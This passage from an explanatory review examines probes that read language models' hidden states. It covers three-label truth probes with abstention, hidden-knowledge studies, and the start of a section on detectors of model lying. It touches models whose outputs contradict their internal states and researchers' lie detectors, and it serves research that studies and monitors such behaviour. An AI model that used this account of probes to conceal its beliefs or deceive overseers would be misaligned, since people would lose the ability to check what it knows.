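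In 2023, *Does It Know?* had already extended contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without an answer key, so that the probe could also return "uncertain". Farquhar and colleagues object that the original method finds whatever feature is most prominent, and this presumably applies to the extension too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe avoids the problem by using labelled examples of all three kinds.

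### Three assumptions behind earlier probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame the failures of earlier probes on three assumptions. One is that truth lies on a single axis from false to true, which leaves no separate place for statements the model can't support as either true or false.

Another assumption is that what the model knows matches the facts about the world. If the model has never encountered Bissau, its hidden state may contain no judgement about whether "Bissau is in Congo" is false, so a probe trained to call the statement false learns to reproduce the researcher's label instead.

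Most probes also rely on the last token to hold information about whether a statement is true, which works only if the model carries that information forward to that token. In one of the paper's examples, a false statement about a city is part of a longer message that ends with a question mark. A mean-difference probe for Llama 3 8B scored 0.39 at the statement's full stop, correctly labelling it false, but 0.95 at the question mark, labelling it true. The same probe gave confident labels to words such as "the" and "city", which come before the statement has a truth value.

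### How sAwMIL finds the informative tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their probe sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier when labels apply to groups of items, called bags, rather than to individual items. Here each bag contains one layer's hidden states for all the tokens in a statement.

For the "true" classifier, true statements are positive bags, which should contain at least one token that signals "true". False and unknown statements are negative bags, which should contain no such token. The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), a method for finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. It is trained to give positive items a score of at least +1 and negative items a score of at most −1.

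Every token in a negative bag has to meet the −1 target. For a positive bag, the method sets a target only for the average, because it doesn't know which token matters. If one of the |B| tokens in bag B scores +1 and the rest score −1, the average is

$$\frac{1-(|B|-1)}{|B|} = \frac{2-|B|}{|B|}$$

"The city of Riga is in Latvia." has eight tokens if we count the full stop, so its average needs to reach only −0.75.

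The method then relabels the tokens by scoring every token in the positive bags with this classifier and selecting a fixed top share. A selected token gets a positive label only if it is in the part of the statement that settles the truth value, such as "Latvia". Suppose 100 true statements contain 800 tokens and the top share is 10%. If 70 of the 80 selected tokens are in that part and the other ten are the word "in", the 70 become positive and the remaining 730 become negative.

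Finally, an ordinary SVM is fitted to the individual tokens with their new labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the whole procedure for "false" and "unknown", which gives them three classifiers, each of which separates one label from the other two. A softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_k = \alpha_k g_k + \beta_k$$

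Here g_k is the score from the classifier for label k, and α_k and β_k are numbers fitted to the data.

Suppose, for example, that hidden states have two coordinates, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 2). The table shows the three resulting SVMs and their outputs for a new statement at (0.8, 0.2), with every α set to 2 and every β to 0.

| Label | Classifier | Score | z | Probability |
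|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | x₁ − x₂/2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.917 |
| false | −x₁ − x₂/2 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 0.037 |
| unknown | x₂ − 1 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.046 |

### When the probe abstains

A probability of 0.917 from a softmax function doesn't mean that the label is right 91.7% of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add conformal prediction, a method that compares each new statement with a calibration set of labelled statements that the probe was not trained on. It first measures how badly the probabilities fit a candidate label y:

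$$s(y) = \frac{1-\big(p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\big)}{2}$$

A score of 0 is a perfect fit and a score of 1 is the worst possible. In the example, s is 0.064 for "true", 0.940 for "false" and 0.936 for "unknown".

Each candidate label then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration statements whose own correct labels fit at least as badly. If c of the n calibration statements have a score at least as high as s(y), the p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose that of 99 calibration statements, 41 score at least 0.064, two at least 0.940 and five at least 0.936. The p-values are then 0.42 for "true", 0.03 for "false" and 0.06 for "unknown".

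The method keeps every label whose p-value is above a cut-off of 0.1. Only "true" passes here, so the probe returns "true". If the p-values were 0.30, 0.15 and 0.02, the probe would abstain because two labels would pass. It would also abstain if they were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, because no label would pass. That can happen when a statement is unlike anything in the calibration set.

With this cut-off, the set of labels that pass will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new statements come from the same source as the calibration set. When the probe returns a single label, that label may be correct less than 90% of the time. For example, if 15 of 100 sets contain two labels, one of them correct, all ten permitted misses could be among the other 85, and only 75 of those 85 single labels, or 88%, would be right. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new subject,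 and "correct" means correct according to the answer key. If the model has learned something false, conformal prediction will not reveal it.

### Three labels against two, and against asking

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested six methods on seven base models and nine chat models, all from 2024. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each subject had 6,903 to 8,500 statements, of which about half contained "not" and 14% to 41% used invented names. They always put a statement and its negation in the same set, whether training, calibration or test.

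The table compares six methods. One is the self-report with six options. Three are two-label probes, including the mean-difference probe and Bürger and colleagues' two-direction probe, with rejected statements counted as "unknown". The other two are sAwMIL and a simpler three-label SVM trained only on the last token. The scores are Matthews correlations averaged over the models. For the last column, each probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other two.

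| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | – |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Three-label SVM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The three-label probes did much better than the others, but sAwMIL's more elaborate training isn't the main reason. When all statements are scored, the simple SVM did slightly better than sAwMIL on the training subjects and slightly worse on new ones. The higher scores that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad emphasise leave out the statements on which sAwMIL abstained. With the chat version of Gemma 7B, for example, it abstained on 35% of both the true and the false statements about medicines.

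sAwMIL has a clearer advantage when nobody tells the probe which token to read. In that test, the probes received every token in a statement, and the SVM's label came from whichever token had the highest score. The SVM's average on new subjects fell from 0.71 to 0.34, while sAwMIL stayed at 0.85 with abstentions left out. This matters for ordinary text, where a claim can end anywhere. It is also unsurprising, because sAwMIL learned from all the tokens and the SVM had only ever seen the last one.

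Self-reports had the lowest average on all three subjects. Even chat models averaged only 0.55, 0.35 and 0.16. The best model, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B, reached 0.82 on cities but only 0.35 on words.

Much of the problem was with the label "unknown". When asked, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave that label to 27% of the statements about invented cities, 1% of those about invented medicines and almost none of those about invented words. The sAwMIL probe, applied to the same model's hidden states, gave it to all of the city and medicine statements and 98% of the word statements.

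However, only the three-label probes were trained on statements with invented names, which made up many of their thousands of labelled examples. The self-report prompt contained no worked examples, and a few showing when to answer "unknown" might have raised the self-report scores considerably. A trained three-label probe can therefore pick out statements with invented names far better than these models do when asked without examples, but it is unclear how much of that difference would remain if the prompt included some.

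### Five tests of a probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ask for evidence beyond high scores. They propose five tests, the last two of which involve editing the model's hidden states.

| Test | What a probe must do |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Label new statements on the training subject correctly |
| Generalization | Label statements on other subjects correctly |
| Selectivity | Avoid calling a statement true or false if it has no truth value or the model couldn't have learned it |
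| Manipulation | Find a direction that predictably changes the model's output when hidden states are shifted along it |
| Locality | Find a direction that mainly affects relevant words when hidden states are shifted along it |

Correlation, generalization and manipulation correspond closely to Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy, uniformity and use. None of the tests corresponds to their standard of coherence. The data include negated statements, but no test checks whether a statement and its negation get opposite labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave it to future work to test logical consistency, for example whether a probe that accepts statement A and statement B also accepts "A and B".

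To test manipulation and locality together, they give the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shift the hidden state at "in" forwards or backwards along the probe's direction for "true". They then compare the change in the log-probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length.

Suppose the forward shift raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.30 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.20, a difference of 0.50. If the same difference for the random ending is 0.10, the effect specific to the correct answer is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Without the random ending for comparison, a shift that raised the probability of both endings equally would look like a success. The researchers divide each effect by the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained, to compare different models and subjects.

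The table shows the pooled results for the stronger of two shifts. There were 48 combinations of model and subject.

| Probe | Average effect | 95% interval | Significant combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 |
| Two-direction probe | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 |
| Three-label SVM | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 |

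The two-direction probe did almost as well as sAwMIL at changing the model's output, but it generalized much worse, with an average Matthews correlation of 0.49 on new subjects. A probe's effect on the output therefore doesn't show that it will label statements correctly.

The test has two weaknesses. The average ignores the sign of each effect, so a direction that made "Latvia" less likely when pushed towards "true" would also count in the probe's favour. The comparison is also with a random ending, so a direction that favoured likely words over unlikely ones could pass. A plausible wrong country, such as Estonia, would be a harder control.

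With the three-label probes, the researchers shifted hidden states only along the direction for "true", so their steering experiments provide no evidence that the models use a signal for "unknown".

### Whether truth and falsehood are opposites

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. The directions for "true" and "false" would have a cosine similarity of −1 if they were exact opposites, but in the experiments they were less opposed, especially for sAwMIL. The effective rank of the two directions, which would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line and can be at most 2, was 1.93 for sAwMIL.

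But this result could come from the way the classifiers are trained. In the two-coordinate example, true and false statements are exact opposites, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the direction for "true" is (1, −½) and the direction for "false" is (−1, −½), so their cosine similarity is −0.6. Both directions point away from the unknown statements because each classifier has to separate its own label from "unknown" as well as from the opposite label.

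A model could therefore have a single axis for truth and a separate direction for "unknown", and the two classifiers would still not be opposites. To check for this, one could remove the "unknown" direction from both classifiers and compare what is left. In the example, this leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are exact opposites. The evidence for a separate "unknown" direction is stronger than the evidence that truth and falsehood need separate directions from each other.

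### What the "unknown" label detects

It is still unclear what that third direction represents. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that models encode a distinct signal for statements that are neither true nor false. But every unknown statement in their data uses invented names, so a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar words.

The researchers tried to make the invented city names realistic. Their program counted which short runs of letters tend to follow one another in real names, then generated new names with the same patterns. They started with 500 invented cities and removed any whose name appeared in a geographical database, which left 310. They then searched the web for each name and removed those that differed from a real city's name by only one or two letters, which left 219. These checks prevent a model from knowing an invented city by accident.

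The invented names are still unfamiliar, though. The real cities all had at least 30,000 inhabitants, and the names of the real medicines had to appear in widely used collections of text. For these subjects, the facts the model could not have learned are therefore almost always the same ones that involve names it has not seen. A probe that succeeds on a new subject could be detecting either property, because invented medicines have unfamiliar names just as invented cities do.

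sAwMIL's errors make the simpler explanation more plausible. Across the 48 combinations of model and subject, it labelled between 94% and 100% of the statements with invented names "unknown". It gave that label to no more than 4% of the true statements, and no more than 3% of the false ones, in any combination. Yet models of this size surely lack some of the facts about real things in the data, such as that a drug called PR-104 is a treatment for tumours. If the label tracked missing knowledge, we would expect it to appear more often on real but obscure statements.

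The probe wasn't trained to use the label that way, because every statement about real things in its training data was marked true or false. When the model doesn't know whether such a statement is true, the probe may sometimes abstain or give a wrong label instead. It would then be good at recognising a city that doesn't exist but much worse at recognising when the model knows nothing about a real city.

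Research on models' errors gives some support to a third signal, but also suggests a narrower interpretation of it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared how models internally produce correct answers and hallucinations (false claims). They argue that when a hallucination comes from an association learned in training, the processing resembles the recall of a fact. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often appear together. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true.

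On this account, "Staakess is in Marbate" could produce a distinctive hidden state because the model has nothing to recall, not just because the names are spelled oddly. But having nothing to recall differs from the definition of "unknown" as too little support for either true or false. A model with weak or conflicting evidence about a real city does recall something, and a strong false association would look like knowledge.

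A difference in where the false statements come from may explain why probes can separate true statements from false ones despite Cheang and colleagues' conclusion. In "Riga is in Estonia", the researcher supplies a country that differs from the one the model associates with Riga, and the hidden state can reflect that mismatch. If the model produces a wrong answer from its own false association, there may be no mismatch to detect. A probe that works on a researcher's list of statements could therefore miss the model's most confident mistakes.

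Better test statements could show whether the "unknown" label depends on unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training data ended, which can involve familiar names. "The mayor of Riga had soup for lunch on 3 March 1994" would also work, because the words are familiar but the fact is almost certainly missing from the model. A probe for missing knowledge should label it "unknown". By contrast, a model has enough information to reject "The city of Staakess is on the surface of the Sun", even though the name is new to it. If a probe labels that statement "unknown" too, it is probably responding to the name.

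## Do the hidden states hold more than the model says?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes labelled statements far more accurately than the models did when asked. Many researchers have concluded from results like this that models know more than they say, even when they have no reason to lie. They may be right, but the probe could also score higher because the researcher asked the model badly, or because the probe learned something from its labelled examples that the model doesn't know.

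### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a language model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting, the former singer of the Police, is a police officer, while a probe on the model's hidden states favours "no". The researchers sorted such disagreements by how confident the model's answer and the probe's answer were.

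- In confabulation, the model is confident of a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confident of the wrong answer and the probe is confident of the right one. The quotation marks are theirs, because a mismatch doesn't show that the model intends to mislead anyone.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

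They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both far weaker than today's models, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent. The last column uses a weighted average of the model's probability and the probe's.

| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
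| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe always did better, but much of its advantage came from better calibration. Suppose the two methods agree on 800 of 1,000 questions. On the other 200, the model gives its answer a 95% probability, while the probe gives the opposite answer 55% and is right 55% of the time. The probe gets 110 of the 200 right and the model gets 90, so the probe is two percentage points ahead overall, even though its probabilities on those 200 questions are all close to 50%.

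Combining the methods helped most on SciQ, which suggests that the model's answers contained information the probe had missed. Confident contradictions of the "deception" kind were common only on CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and thought a better one probably existed, especially for CREAK.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

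Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a score ranks many possible answers to the same question:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here S is any method that uses the model to score an answer to question q, and Ω contains every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã. The bracket equals 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. K is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly, which is close to an AUROC for a single question.

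One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how four methods scored six answers using Gemma 2 9B. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second adjusts for the answer's length by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities. P(True) comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct.

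| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
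| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so it gets three pairs right. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so it gets five right. Its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1.

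K measures whether the hidden states contain enough information to choose between the answers, which is a weaker requirement than recognising a correct answer on its own. A probe with a perfect K can therefore still label answers incorrectly. This probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six answers.

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its internal states has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

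### Answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by putting about 1,700 questions to the models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess.

For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. A text judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared the answers with the answer key. The prompt asked only for the answer, so the judge's input included no reasoning. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

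The probe had a higher average K than any of the three output scores for every model and every question type. Its average advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a 40% advantage could mean a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. P(True) was always the best of the output scores, and Llama's gap was small because its P(True) worked well.

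Gemma's gap is large partly because its outputs ranked the answers badly. K can't exceed 1, so a probe can be 57% better than the best output score only if that score is below 0.64. Random scores would average about 0.5.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but when the researchers added it to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

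Luck is an unlikely explanation. Questions about spouses had more than 200 candidate answers on average, so a random score would seldom put the correct one first. The probe also can't simply be giving higher scores to answers that the model is likely to write, because the model was very unlikely to write these answers.

But the added answers also come from a database of real people and companies, whereas a model that doesn't know someone's spouse may invent a name. A probe could therefore rank the correct answer first because it detects that the name belongs to a real person, without any information about whom that person married. A good control would be to add a name that correctly answers a different question, such as the name of someone else's spouse. If the probe often ranked that name first too, the 9% would be much less impressive.

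Even if the knowledge is real, it is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer when the samples lacked it raised accuracy to 32.0%, but only someone who already knows the answer can do that.

### A better way to ask

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every output score, but a study can try only a few. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, for example, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared a mean-difference probe, built from 50 labelled questions, with the model's length-normalised answer probabilities. They used the probe to choose answers in multiple-choice tests, and on one set of science questions it raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 48% to 80%. They concluded that the model's internal representation contained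 more information about correctness than its output did.

But answer probabilities may be a weak baseline. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this method cloze scoring and contrasts it with lettered scoring, where the prompt lists all the options and the model's answer is the most probable letter. In cloze scoring, as in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice mode, the model never sees the other options.

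Under cloze scoring, a model that would write "photosynthesis" may give little probability to "the process by which plants make food", even if it would pick that option from a list. So the 48% may understate how well Qwen could answer if the prompt listed the options.

Lettered scoring has an advantage over the probe because it lets the model compare the options, while the probe scores each answer separately. The comparison is still a fair test of whether the model has hidden knowledge, because knowledge isn't hidden if the model gives the right answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question.

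The probe's largest gains were on TruthfulQA, and these may not reflect hidden knowledge either. A probe trained on TruthfulQA raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on it from 28.7% to 80.4%. Probes trained on science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models. Armstrong and colleagues took this to mean that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. But the TruthfulQA probe may also have learned how the test's true answers tend to be written, such as that they often deny a popular belief. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on the words of the same answers.

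Gekhman and colleagues' output baseline is stronger than cloze scoring because they used P(True), which involves asking the model directly about each answer. They could probably have improved it by also showing the model other answers it had given. Kadavath and colleagues found that this improved P(True) on short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues' questions all have short answers.

### The right ranking with the wrong cut-off

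Sometimes a model's output contains the information, but its written answers don't show it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The smallest version of Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions and was right on exactly half. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.96, even on types of argument left out of the probe's training.

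The researchers then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". But the margin was generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89.

For example, two valid conclusions might have margins of 3.4 and 3.1, and two invalid ones 2.7 and 2.5. With a cut-off of zero, the model accepts all four. With a cut-off of about 2.93, the average value that Villuri and colleagues fitted, it gets all four right. On the real data, changing the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states.

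The table shows how the comparison changed with the size of the model. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Qwen 3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The 8B model gave worse written answers than the 4B model, partly because 113 of its answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO", but its margins were slightly better. Comparing the probe only with written answers would therefore show a large gap at 8B, nearly all of it due to the response format.

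Changing the cut-off doesn't fix every prompt. When the researchers replaced "YES" and "NO" with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of only 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters reversed.

A poor cut-off could explain some of the disagreements in the 2023 study, especially on CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were at chance. It can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The logic prompts contain everything needed to answer the questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' questions require the model to recall facts, such as who wrote a book. The small differences at 4B and 8B may therefore not carry over to recalled facts.

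### What the labelled examples teach

A probe learns from labelled examples, while the model usually answers without any. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs before asking it the test questions. The probe on the original model was still 1.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model's answers on BoolQ, but those answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK.

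A few examples in the prompt can also help. When Villuri and colleagues showed the smallest Qwen model four worked examples, its accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The examples mainly shifted the margins so that about half were negative, and left the ranking of the conclusions much the same.

A probe can learn facts about its subject from labels, as well as where to put a cut-off. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained a linear regression on hidden states to estimate statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets. They found it more accurate than the models' written answers and concluded that the hidden states contain richer economic information than the models reveal. But a model could represent only that a county is rural and depends on mining, and the regression could learn from its training data that such counties have high unemployment.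 The estimate would then combine information from the hidden states with a pattern learned from the training data.

This objection has less force against Gekhman and colleagues. They removed the test questions from the training set, and a probe can't work out who wrote one book from learning who wrote 500 others. The probe could still have learned from the labels what correct answers tend to look like, as with real and invented names. The model had no such training when P(True) was measured. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model to judge answers using the same 2,000 questions and then measure P(True) again.

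If the fine-tuned model did as well as the probe, the original model must already have had the information, because fine-tuning on other people's marriages can't teach a model whom a particular person married. The result would show that reading hidden states isn't the only way to get the information out. The evidence strongly supports the claim that a model's ordinary answers understate what it has retained, but a comparison with three output scores can't establish that no way of asking would reveal the rest.

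The final hidden state is also hard to separate from the output. A model calculates its score for each token as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these numbers and scores for more than 100,000 tokens, so someone who had all the scores could normally work out the final hidden state. A linear probe on that state is therefore, in principle, also a score based on the output. The final layer can hold hidden knowledge only in the sense that a limited list of simple output scores, such as P(True), misses it.

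### What hidden states add to other clues

Instead of asking which method scores higher, a researcher can combine all the available clues and measure how much the hidden states add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define this gain as

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

S* is a classifier that uses the prompt, the text of the answer, the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers. S* + H also uses a probe on the hidden states. Both classifiers were tested with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

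In one task, the models had to recall the official identifier for an attack technique or a software weakness, and an answer was wrong if the identifier didn't exist. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004. In the other task, answering multiple-choice questions, they raised it by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the classifier could also use the whole response.

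In the first task, a classifier that saw only Qwen's identifiers already had an AUROC of 0.98, presumably because it had learned which ones were real. That left almost nothing for a probe to add, so the tiny gain doesn't mean that the hidden states contained little information. This kind of test shows whether a probe is useful for catching errors, but not what the model knows, because the other clues can include facts that the classifier learned from its training labels.

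The text of an answer can also be a strong clue to whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as probes or better. For the 4B model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were obviously wrong from the text alone.

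Hidden states also add only a modest amount in other comparisons. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that adjusting for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper also notes that correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the model need not represent it at all. Cheang and colleagues reached a similar view when they found that a model's learned false associations look much like recalled facts in its hidden states.

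### Reading another model's hidden states

A probe that predicts a model's errors may only be detecting hard questions, as Kadavath and colleagues noted of their own predictor. In that case, another model's hidden states should predict those errors equally well. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training two kinds of probe to predict whether a subject model would answer a question correctly. One kind used the subject model's hidden states after the question but before any answer, and the other used a different model's hidden states for the same question.

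The table shows the AUROC of the subject model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. A positive number means the subject model's own hidden states were more useful, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains math problems.

| Subject model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
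|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.021* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018* | −0.012 | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.007 | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022* | −0.006 | +0.015* | −0.009 |

On the full sets of factual questions, another model's hidden states usually predicted a model's errors at least as well as the model's own did. Gemma was the exception, but its hidden states were also generally the best at predicting other models' errors, so its advantage may have had little to do with self-knowledge.

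Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that perfectly predicted Llama's errors would predict Gemma's with about 80% accuracy without any information about Gemma. To remove this effect, they scored the same probes only on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. On these questions, each model's own hidden states predicted its correctness slightly better than another model's did for facts, but not for mathematics.

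Both the advantage and the signal itself are small. The paper also gives each difference as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so the approximate AUROCs can be worked out. For Gemma on TriviaQA, its own probe had an AUROC of about 0.75 on all questions. On the disagreements, its AUROC was only about 0.53, and the probe on the other model was at about 0.50, which is chance.

Choosing only disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage. If the other model's hidden states contain a signal about its own success, a probe will learn to use it, because it usually predicts the subject model's success too. On the disagreements, that prediction is always wrong. The other model's probe would then do badly even if the subject model's hidden states contained little extra information. The difference would still show that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but its size wouldn't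 measure how much.

These results weaken the argument that a model has private knowledge if a probe can predict its errors. They do much less to weaken Gekhman and colleagues' claim, for which there are at least three replies.

1. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranks different answers to the same question, and the difficulty of a question can't help with that because it is the same for every answer.
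2. Hidden knowledge doesn't have to be private. If Llama's and Gemma's hidden states both favour "Volvo Buses", the natural explanation is that both models learned the fact. What matters is whether Gemma's output reflects what Gemma learned.
3. Factual questions are where Ashuach and colleagues did find a difference between models, and Gekhman and colleagues studied only factual questions.

The second reply holds only if the probe depends on knowledge of the fact rather than on how the answer looks. A model too weak to know the facts would be a useful comparison. If a probe on its hidden states ranked the answers just as well, the ranking probably wouldn't come from knowledge of who made what.

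### Probes that work on one type of task

Orgad and others (2025) reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model's hidden states sometimes point to the correct answer when the model writes a wrong one. They read the hidden states at the answer's tokens. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers from the same model. Gekhman and colleagues later extended this to 1,000 answers.

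But their probes could transfer only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and others concluded that models encode several separate notions of truthfulness instead of a universal one. According to Li and colleagues, the probes also generalised little better than a baseline that used only the model's output scores.

Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compared with cloze scoring, a probe trained on science questions improved the accuracy of two small models on world history by 13 to 22 points. On a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested by 11 to 27 points. It also did not help when the models wrote their own answers to trivia questions. Using the probe to choose the best of five answers gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's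 first choice.

These failures may occur because the model represents correctness differently for each type of task, as Orgad and others think, or because each probe learned cues that happen to work for one type. Either way, the researcher needs labelled examples from the type of task the probe will be used on.

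## Judges of lying that read the text or the activations

A model's answers are at least some evidence of what it believes when it has no reason to mislead anyone, but they are misleading when it lies. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use other evidence to tell whether a model believes what it says. Text judges are second models that read what the subject model wrote. Activation judges read its hidden states, using either a probe or a second model that describes them in words.

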